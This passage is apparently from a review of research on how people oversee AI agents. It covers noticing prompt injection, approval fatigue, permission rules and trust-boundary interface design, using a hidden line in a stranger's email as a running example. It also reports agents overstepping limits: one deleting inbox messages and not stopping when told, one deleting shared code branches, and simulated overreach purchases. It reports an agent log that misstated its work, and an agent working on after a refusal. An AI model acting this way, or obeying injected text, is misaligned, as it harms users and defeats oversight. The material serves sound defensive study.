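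Li and colleagues describe randomly assigning 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers only with the second set of group sizes, and only if each person's three tasks are counted separately. So 8.6% seems to mean 47 of 549 tasks, although the paper presents it as a share of participants. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at some point. The discrepancy in group sizes matters because the comparison between warnings is fair only if people were assigned to them at random.

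At least one of the task questionnaires ended by revealing that the agent's output had been manipulated and asking how serious that was. If the others did the same, people knew about the attacks before they answered for their second task, and unsuspecting users would notice fewer attacks than the study reports. The same question undermines Li and colleagues' conclusion that people recognise risky tasks but don't act any more safely. Their evidence is that people rated the problem in a medical task at 4.33 out of 5 for severity but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks. People gave those ratings after being told about the manipulation, so the ratings don't show whether they recognised the risk during the task.

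The 2.7% figure counts only participants who described how the attack worked. But someone who finds a cover letter odd and refuses to send it has protected herself, even if she has never heard of hidden text. The published rates come from questionnaire answers, so they do not show how many people would have used the tampered results.

### When the code looks fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured what people handed over. The study gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement. In the other two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, and were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

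Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They readily caught the visible failures, but the experiment showed them the problem and would not let them continue until the checks passed. People evidently respond when software identifies a fault and stops them, but this does not establish how they would respond to a fainter signal, such as a coloured label.

In one task, the agent had to total a gym member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to check its work in general terms. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got towards a test of that kind:

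| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. Laziness explains very little of this, since people did more than they had to in all but six cases. The biggest loss came when people checked in general terms without thinking about what might be wrong. Five times, people produced the evidence they needed but misread it.

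The experiment was about faulty code rather than untrusted content, which limits what we can learn from it about trust boundaries. Whether code is faulty doesn't depend on where it came from, but text from an untrusted source may still be true, like the colleague's message about Thursday. A programmer can also find a defect by running the code, but the manager can't test the summary to find out who first wrote "urgent". She would have to open the emails herself.

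Many participants treated a pass from the checks as the all-clear, even though they had been told how little it meant. A notice above the manager's summary that the emails had been scanned for threats would probably encourage the same mistake. Some participants also asked the agent to check its own work. That would be a worse idea for the manager, because an ordinary assistant would reread the hidden line before answering her.

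Catching one failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single good summary could undo the manager's caution after she catches her assistant in a mistake.

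### Confidence and expertise

Participants in the programming study rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had succeeded. Success rates ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50.

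Halfway through, the researchers showed every participant how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. The feedback may have taught them to look harder, but practice could also explain the improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed.

Li and colleagues found no link between confidence and noticing either. People who were confident beforehand that they could spot problems in AI output noticed something in 8.04% of cases, compared with 8.89% for less confident people. How often people said they double-checked AI made no difference. The similar rates are better evidence against relying on confidence than the gap between people's general confidence and the 2.7% rate of correct answers. That 2.7% covers only the static notice, and the bar for a correct answer was very high.

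People who distrusted the particular output an agent had just produced reported something unusual in 23.19% of cases, compared with 7.02% for everyone else. Li and colleagues call this trust predictive, but they measured it after the agent had produced its output, so noticing something odd may well have caused the distrust.

People's sense of how carefully they had checked was a somewhat better guide. In the programming study, they rated their thoroughness at 4.14 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call everything thorough. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, although they must have spent some of that time on the repair. The manager's IT department would learn little about how well she oversees her assistant by asking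 if she is sure, and perhaps a bit more by asking what she checked.

The two studies seem to disagree about experts. Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people who worked in IT noticed fewer attacks than everyone else:

| Warning | IT professionals who noticed something | Others who noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 18.4% | 21.5% |
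| Interruptive alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The researchers give no significance test for these differences, which are small. The first row is about 14 of 207 tasks against 33 of 342, and a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in four. The researchers also steered the coding and medical tasks towards people with relevant backgrounds, so experts may have faced subtler attacks.

In the programming study, expertise helped. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Both results would make sense if knowing a subject helps people find mistakes in it but does not help them work out where an agent's text came from. But the paradox is not yet well enough established to need an explanation.

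### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

In both of those experiments, people worked with an agent and judged its output. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who watched an agent work. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to share their data. The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern.

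Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. This within-subjects design compares each participant with themselves, which reduces the effect of differences between people. To oversee Operator, participants watched recordings of it. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

People overseeing the agent avoided the trick more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, according to Tang and colleagues' table, although they write that it was 14. In four other tasks, everyone avoided the trick in both conditions, and in the remaining two the overseers did worse. Some of the improvements were large. In one task, 33% of people working alone unticked a pre-ticked box, while 80% of those overseeing Operator avoided the problem. But each percentage is based on only about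 eleven people, so one person can change it by about nine percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from human oversight. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator worked without an overseer. It avoided eleven of the dark patterns itself and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five were exactly the ones on which overseers scored lowest. Averaging the published rates for each group of tasks gives this:

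| What Operator did without an overseer | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the dark pattern (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

In the first row, the overseers mostly had to let a sound agent carry on. In the second, they had a real decision to make and got it wrong nearly half the time, even though Operator would have stopped to ask. They still did better than people alone, perhaps because a pause drew attention to something they would otherwise have overlooked. The results also look better because Tang and colleagues deliberately picked the agent that had done best.

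People said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks in which they oversaw an agent, compared with 59% of those they did alone. The interviews help to explain this small difference. Several participants had looked only at the product the agent chose. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one of them said. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the browser, and missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done what it did.

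So people avoided more tricks while noticing slightly fewer. They often avoided them by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a reasonable tactic that works even when people don't understand the trick. But every website contained a dark pattern, so the experiment could not measure how often nervous overseers would stop a harmless task. Participants also had nothing to lose by abandoning a task, whereas the manager has a client who wants his price list.

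Dark patterns are only partly comparable to the stranger's email. A site's owner creates them, and the system described earlier, which masks untrusted parts of web pages, assumes that the owner is honest, so it would leave most of them unmarked. The narrowing of attention seems more likely to apply to the email. A manager who reads a summary sees only what the assistant selected, and if a hidden instruction has made it leave out a message, nothing on the screen will prompt her to look for it.

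### Nobody has tested the label itself

No published study appears to have tested whether trust labels change how people handle an agent's output, or whether people can tell quarantined output from trusted output. This may be partly because none of the products Wang and colleagues surveyed had visible trust labels to test. But researchers could test a mock-up, as browser researchers did with pictures of address bars.

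In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) tested an approval card that shows whether an action's details came from the user or the web page. They used a simulated user that always refused high-risk actions, and they acknowledge that only a study with people could establish how many attacks a person would catch.

The closest test of provenance on real readers concerns academic research. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI's answer into claims and matches each one to evidence in the source documents. Twenty-six researchers used both this tool and ordinary citations. They trusted the AI's answers less with the tool than with ordinary citations, but edited its text in much the same way. They liked the idea of checking each claim, but time pressure, delays and a complicated interface made it difficult.

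A much larger experiment labelled the AI system itself. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell people what they want to hear. Some people saw no label, some saw a plain notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning about sycophancy, with or without a description of its effects. The plain notice had no measurable effect. The sycophancy warnings made people see the chatbot as less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

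In both experiments, the extra information changed people's opinion of the AI more than it changed what they did with its output. A trust label could fail in the same way. The manager might read "from an outside sender", believe it, and still treat the packaging offer as urgent. But neither experiment involved an attacker, and neither label told people which text a stranger could have written. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tests labels such as "high confidence" or "85%", which concern whether an answer is accurate. A trust label serves a different purpose, because the assistant shouldn't take instructions from the stranger's email even if the email is entirely accurate.

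In a small deception experiment, most participants followed at least some bad advice that carried no label. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, 2025) had 15 people set up a computer with help from a security chatbot. Its advice was good for the first three tasks and then, without their knowledge, harmful for the last two. Eight people carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it. They were most suspicious when the advice contradicted what they already knew, such as when it told them to turn off the automatic screen lock. They readily installed several antivirus programs at once, which is bad practice but sounds sensible.

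Participants who followed the chatbot's advice did not necessarily believe it. They were instructed to base their decisions on it and had no internet access to look anything up. Some may have understood the problem and followed the instructions anyway.

### Which parts of understanding did researchers measure?

The three main studies measured only some of what it takes to understand a boundary:

| Part of understanding | Li and colleagues | Dissanayake and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
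|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the boundary exists | No | No | No |
| Telling which side an item is on | Indirectly: did the output seem unusual? | No: the defects had no outside source | Indirectly: did the page seem manipulative? |
| Predicting what the boundary prevents | No | By analogy: did people allow for the limits of the checks? | No |
| Acting on what they know | No: questionnaire answers only | Yes, for faulty code | Yes, by approving or skipping recorded tasks |

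The first row is empty because the researchers gave people no boundary to know about. The second row matters most for trust labels. The indirect measures are weaker than they look because output can seem unusual without being untrusted and, more commonly, can be untrusted without seeming unusual. In a busy inbox, the stranger's "urgent" looks as ordinary as the colleague's line about Thursday, so even a reader who noticed everything unusual would flag neither.

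Researchers could test this directly by giving people a summary like the manager's, with labels for half of the participants, and asking who could have influenced each sentence and what the assistant's quarantine would stop. They could then watch what people did with the draft reply. Some inboxes would have to contain no attack, so that the researchers could distinguish people who recognise untrusted content from people who suspect everything.

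## Do approval prompts and permission rules keep people in control?

An approval prompt is easier for the sales manager to judge than a trust label, because she only has to decide whether the assistant should send this file to this person, not work out who influenced each sentence of her summary. Most of the production systems Wang and colleagues surveyed use such prompts, and many also let people set limits in advance. Phones had both methods long before agents did.

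### Permission lists on phones

Android phones used to show a list of an app's permissions, such as access to the internet or the user's contacts, just before the user installed it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25, both from autumn 2011.

In the laboratory, researchers watched people install a coupon app on their own phones, then asked what had been on the last page. Four of 24 people (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten knew about the permissions list but hadn't looked at it this time, including three who said they used to look but had stopped. The other ten didn't know the list existed. In the online survey, 17% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

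Few people understood what they were accepting. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3% got all three right. The marking was strict, because respondents had to choose every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of all answers included at least one correct option. The large category headings seem to have misled many people. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

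People found it especially hard to tell what an app could not do. The researchers asked the laboratory participants whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the 21 people whose app lacked the permission, eleven thought it could send texts, often because it had access to the internet or to phone calls. One of these eleven had some experience writing Android apps. To answer correctly, a person had to know that sending texts required its own permission, and Android had 134 permissions. An agent's user would face the same difficulty. If a screen listed "read email" and "create drafts", the manager would have to guess whether creating a draft includes attaching any file the firm owns.

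The lists did help a minority. Five of the 25 participants could describe a time they had rejected an app because of its permissions, although two of them were very poor at explaining what permissions meant. Felt and colleagues suggested that the few people who understood permissions could protect everyone else by writing reviews, and six participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Such reviews would not help the manager much, because nobody else has received a request to send this file to this client.

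### The same permission in a different context

A list shown at installation cannot reflect what the app is doing when it uses a permission. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones logged each use of protected data and occasionally took a screenshot. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants some of the screenshots, told them what data an app had been requesting at that moment, and asked whether they would have blocked the request.

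People wanted to block 35% of 423 requests. They wanted to block 29% when the app was visible on the screen and 43% when it was running out of sight. Their most common reason was that the request seemed unrelated to the app's purpose. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one participant said. She might still be willing to share her location with a weather app.

People expressed these wishes after the event, when blocking a request would have had no consequences. They also often didn't know which permission was involved. Before the researchers told them, they had picked the right one from a list of five in only 24% of the cases they later wanted to block. Still, the results show that whether people find a request acceptable depends on more than the type of data, so a single yes or no for each permission will often be wrong.

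A phone could not ask the user every time, because apps used the twelve most sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour. Asking only the first time would not work either, because someone who agrees while using an app may object when it keeps collecting her location after she has put the phone away. Wijesekera and colleagues predicted people's choices fairly well from the app, whether it was visible, and the person's other answers. The choices depended heavily on the person, but standard privacy questionnaires did not predict them. A later paper, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), describes a compromise in which the phone decides the clear cases itself and asks the user only about the rest.

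The compromise is harder for an agent. A phone can detect which app is on the screen, which helps predict whether its owner will object. The manager's assistant may have only the client's untrusted email to base that prediction on.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Developers who use coding agents have probably answered more approval prompts than anyone else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts they see, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic treats these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

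Approval rates alone don't show whether people catch harmful requests. Most requests from a coding agent are for routine things like running a test, and should be approved. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of requests. Someone who approves 93% refuses seventy in every thousand, but the rate doesn't show whether the harmful request is among those seventy.

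Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they evidently don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan because they want the job done differently, so this rejection rate doesn't show that they read the other prompts carelessly.

To measure carelessness, researchers need requests they know are harmful. Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did when they had already seen fifty or more prompts.

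The habituation experiments would predict this decline. However, Anthropic does not report choosing the moment at random, and testers who got through fifty prompts may have been hurrying from the start. The testers may also have been less careful because, like the role-players in the bank study, they had none of their own work to protect. And Anthropic published the result to support replacing prompts with automatic review. So 13.6% may be too low for developers working on their own projects, but they would have to catch dangerous commands at nearly four times that rate to catch even half of them.

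Even a careful person sometimes cannot tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so closer attention to the prompt would not have helped. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in that script. The problem was different in 80 reports, where the user had switched to "YOLO mode", which approves everything automatically, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. Reports of trouble cannot show how often users approve opaque commands or use YOLO mode when nothing goes wrong.

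Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, about half of the people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python script, and in practice a script can do almost anything. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person.

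Someone who has switched off the prompts may still be supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That makes sense for code, since a developer can usually undo a bad edit, but a manager can't stop an email that an agent has already sent.

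### What developers say about their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents and then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. Both can be true, because someone who understands agents well may know that agents' reports about themselves can be wrong. But nearly half of the interviewees, who had to explain their understanding at length, described it as partial or non-existent. One reported understanding only the output and other "observable things".

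An agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents, which may work at the same time and out of the user's sight. One interviewee said of sub-agents' actions and instructions that "honestly, you can't really perceive that". This makes a trust boundary harder to follow. If the manager's assistant sent a sub-agent to read the packaging supplier's website, the stranger's claims would pass through two models before she saw them, and she might not know that a sub-agent had visited the site.

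Another interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which eventually stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Most prompts only let people refuse the single action. If the manager refused to let the assistant attach the customer list, the assistant might still paste the names into the body of the email.

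The 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions described a wide range of habits:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

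The third figure is probably too low, because respondents were reporting on their own attention. The last two figures reflect a sensible way to ration that attention, which should work well against an agent that makes an obvious mistake but is less suited to prompt injection. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant access if it was read-only, but reading is how a stranger's instructions reach the agent. A careful attacker would also try to produce a request that looks expected, such as one to add an attachment to a reply that was due anyway.

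People who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action an agent might ask to take. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not significant. The code and the actions need separate checks because an agent can read a password or send data elsewhere without leaving a trace in the finished code.

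Often approving one type of action out of seven without close review is a low bar, and it may be sensible for harmless requests. But 36% of developers often did so for requests to use the internet, outside services or connected tools, the largest share for any type. These actions can bring in untrusted content and send out private data. Requests to read secrets got the closest review, but 21% of developers still often approved them without it. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to review requests less closely.

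Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. A survey can't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, but this one gives reason to doubt that publicising incidents would be enough to make developers more careful.

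### Rules written in advance

People might do better if they decided what to allow before the work began, when no action was waiting for their answer. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day that included email, an airport trip and some paperwork. Eleven were necessary, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the assigned task required or authorised.

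One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest, including all seven overreaches, to the person to decide. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed actions first | Set their own rules |
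|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules group also did worse than the group with automatic review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

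The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to a person. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 had run automatically. The "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions but also blocked 11 actions that the task needed.

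When the assistant did ask for approval, people who had set rules approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. The comparison is slightly unfair, because people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it and might well have refused. But this can't explain the whole gap, since 60% of the overreach in the rules group went ahead even when the automatic blocks are counted. Perhaps people saw the prompts as a formality because they felt their rules had already done some of the checking, but the experiment did not record their reasons.

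Choosing "ask" as a cautious middle option only postpones the decision to a moment when the person wants to get on with something. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want in some of the same situations. During the day, the assistant asked 56 times for approval of an overreach that the person had said it should never do, and people approved 24 of those requests. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but if so, those reasons came from an assistant that was already working and a prompt that described the action without recommending either answer.

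Some rules were also hard to write. "Never send anything" would have blocked messages the task needed, and "always send" would have allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The task didn't require any private information, so "never" would have blocked two overreaches there without interfering with the task. But 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information, since they could not have known in advance that the task didn't need it.

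All three groups reported a high sense of control, and the rules group did not differ reliably from the other two. Like confidence in the earlier experiments, a sense of control was a poor indicator of how well people were protected.

Assignment to the groups was only partly random, which limits what the experiment can show. After the first 100 submissions, Yan put every new participant in the rules group to increase its size. The gap was 25.0 points among the randomised participants alone, so the later arrivals did not create it. But only 16 of the randomised participants were in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Chance would rarely produce a group that small if the groups were meant to be the same size. Some people assigned to it may have given up during the extra set-up, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

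The overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, buying $12 travel insurance and buying a $25 lounge pass. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about the phone call approved it, as did 30 of the 34 people who reviewed each action. Many of them would probably have welcomed the call in real life. Excluding the call, the rules group still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% for the group that reviewed each action.

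Real overreach can be more serious. Anthropic describes a developer who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete old branches on a shared server, though the developer may have meant only those on one computer. In both cases, the overreach came from an attempt to help the user. Participants in Yan's experiment faced no requests planted by an attacker and didn't risk their own money or messages.

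### The price of catching one harmful request

Even if people review each request properly, the review may not be worth the effort. In an invented example, one request in 1,000 is harmful, each request takes 15 seconds to review, and the overseer catches half of the harmful ones. On average, she spends about 8.3 hours reviewing 2,000 requests to catch one harmful request, and she approves another harmful one in that time.

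The general formula is:

review time per catch = time per request ÷ (share of requests that are harmful × share of those that she catches)

Changing only the share of harmful requests gives this:

| Harmful requests | Requests reviewed per catch | Review time per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 83 hours |

The other two numbers have less room to improve. If the overseer caught every harmful request instead of half, the time per catch would fall only to 4.2 hours. The estimate of fifteen seconds per prompt is a little high, since the people with rules in Yan's experiment took about nine. At that speed, each catch would take five hours if she still caught half.

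Hurrying can easily make things worse. If she spent five seconds on each request and caught a tenth of the harmful ones, she would spend nearly 14 hours reviewing for each harmful request she caught, and she would miss nine others. If she spent 15 seconds on each request and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, each catch would take about 31 hours.

The share of harmful requests among those the overseer reviews matters most because designers can change it by a factor of ten or more. Suppose code could approve nine in ten of the harmless requests and pass all the harmful ones to her. About one in 100 of the requests she saw would then be harmful, and she would spend 50 minutes reviewing for each one she caught. With fewer prompts, she might also pay more attention to each. But if the code wrongly approved some harmful requests, she would never see them, and she could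 not tell from her review time alone that this was happening.

Spending 8.3 hours to catch one harmful request would be reasonable if it kept the whole customer list from a stranger, but absurd if it only prevented the purchase of an unwanted $12 insurance policy. If the manager answered forty prompts a day, she would spend ten minutes a day on them and catch one harmful request about every fifty working days. She would check each request carefully and approve nearly all of them.

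## Which interface designs help people judge what an agent is doing?

Whether the manager's forty prompts a day help her depends on what they show and where that information comes from. Much of the advice on designing such screens is older than AI agents, and researchers have tested little of it on people who supervise agents.

### Distinctions that matter to the user

In *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems*, Yee (2002) proposed ten principles for software that people can use safely. One of them, appropriate boundaries, is that the interface should show, and the system should enforce, the distinctions that matter to the user.

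Code may not enforce the distinctions a user cares about. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", an instruction that no code enforced. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Code can also enforce a distinction that means little to the user. For example, it might strictly separate a tool called `create_draft` from one called `send_message`, when the manager cares about whether a stranger gets her customers' names.

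The rules in Yan's experiment used distinctions that most people recognise, such as spending and sending. To apply them to real tools, Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort each tool by its name, description and inputs. On 100 unfamiliar tools, chosen to include hard cases, the model agreed with human annotators about the main type of action 90% of the time, but about the complete set of types only 69% of the time. The model relies on descriptions written by the tool's maker, who could disguise a dangerous tool. The program also sorts tools rather than individual requests, so sending the price list and sending the customer list would both count as "send". The manager would understand these categories more easily than tool names, but she couldn't use them to tell those two requests apart, which is what she most needs to do.

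Yee's other principles include letting users easily review and revoke the permissions they have granted. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including versions of Claude and ChatGPT. These agents let people change their permissions later, which most of the 21 research proposals in the same survey overlooked. But they tended to offer either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could hardly inspect or control. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser.

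### Who writes the description?

Another of Yee's principles is the trusted path, a channel between the user and the trusted part of the system that no other software can imitate or alter. On a screen, this means an area that untrusted software cannot write to. Windows has a similar protection in Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which ordinary programs cannot intercept, so someone who presses it before logging in reaches the real login screen and not a copy.

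Agents complicate this because the model that proposes an action may also write the sentence describing it. Suppose the stranger's hidden line has worked, and the assistant is about to attach the customer list. The manager sees "Send the client the file he asked for?", written by the same model that read the hidden line. Showing the question in a secure window would not help, because the window protects the words only after the model has chosen them.

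A trusted path for approvals therefore needs program code to fill in the file, recipient and tool from the request that will actually run. If any of these changes after the manager clicks "Send", the code has to require a new approval. The model's explanation could still appear underneath, marked as the assistant's account, because she may want to know why it proposed the action.

An agent's account of its actions can mislead even when nobody is attacking the agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant had an agent order a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket contained only two.

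*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examines what agents include in summaries of their own work. It cites interviews with seventeen developers who oversaw agents mainly through spot checks and rules of thumb. People who work that way may read the summary and little else, which makes it more important that the agent writes it reliably.

### Marking documents and windows

Windows adds a trust label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet. Since the 2010 version, Microsoft Office has quarantined these files in Protected View, a restricted, read-only mode with a coloured bar at the top and an "Enable Editing" button that users click to endorse the file. A manager can read a stranger's brochure in this mode without deciding whether to trust it.

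The button is the weak point because a malicious document can't write on the bar but can include instructions to click "Enable Editing". Attackers have often disguised such instructions as messages from Microsoft. A trusted path keeps the controls genuine, but it doesn't stop untrusted text from including instructions for using them.

In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros in Office files from the internet and removed the button that let users turn them on with one click. A user who needs a macro now has to change a setting on the file itself or use another deliberate workaround. The security company Proofpoint reported that year that attackers' use of macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, when the block had only begun to reach users. Many attackers had moved to other kinds of file, including disk images, whose contents did not always inherit the mark showing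 that a file came from the internet. These figures describe attackers' choices, and little seems to have been published on whether Office users know what Protected View prevents.

Qubes OS, an operating system for people with strong security needs, runs programs in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Someone might use one for banking, one for work and one for opening strangers' attachments. The user chooses a colour for each one, and the system draws a border of that colour around that machine's windows. Programs inside a window cannot change the border. By default, Qubes also prevents them from filling the whole screen, because they could then draw a fake desktop with fake borders. Copying text from one virtual machine to another takes an extra key combination, so the user has to deliberately allow each transfer.

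This follows Yee's principle closely, since the user picks the distinctions and the system displays and enforces them. However, no controlled experiment appears to have tested whether the borders prevent mistakes. People overlooked plainer signs in browsers, although someone who chooses to install Qubes probably pays more attention than most.

The borders work because each window belongs to one virtual machine. The manager's summary blends three emails, so a border around it would have a single colour, and she would learn no more from it than from the orange mark. An agent could make better use of borders if it quoted people instead of paraphrasing them. The manager would have more to read, but she would know who wrote "urgent", because code would copy the stranger's words from the email into a marked box and keep the assistant's comments outside it.

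### Permission through an ordinary action

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed building permission into actions people already take. The system supplies small controls, such as a camera button, that an app can place in its own window. When the user presses the button, the system treats the press as permission to use the camera. Microsoft's patent on the idea, *User-driven access control*, also covers gestures that reveal what the user wants. File pickers can work the same way, with the system displaying the user's files and the app receiving only the one the user picks.

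Because this design never shows a permission question, users can't become habituated to one. It also ties permission to a purpose, which the old Android lists failed to do. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that separate dialogs may be unnecessary for data that apps mostly use in response to something the user has just done, but recommends asking separately about use in the background. *How to Ask for Permission*, by Felt, Egelman and colleagues, offers guidelines for choosing the right method for each permission, and a preliminary evaluation of them suggested that phones could show fewer warnings.

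But most of what an agent does resembles background use. For example, the manager doesn't pick the price list herself when the assistant attaches it. An agent that can move the mouse could also press the permission button itself, so the system would have to distinguish the manager's clicks from the agent's.

The idea still works at the start and end of a task. When the manager drags the price list into the conversation, the system could give the assistant access to that file alone. Or the assistant could draft the reply and leave the attachment to her. She would then choose the file in a window that the system controls, and code would attach exactly that file. Having to choose the file herself would keep her from approving the assistant's choice with a reflexive click. It would take her a few more seconds, and she could still pick the wrong file. Roesner and colleagues designed their system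 for apps, so its value for agents is still an inference.

### A prompt that shows the consequence

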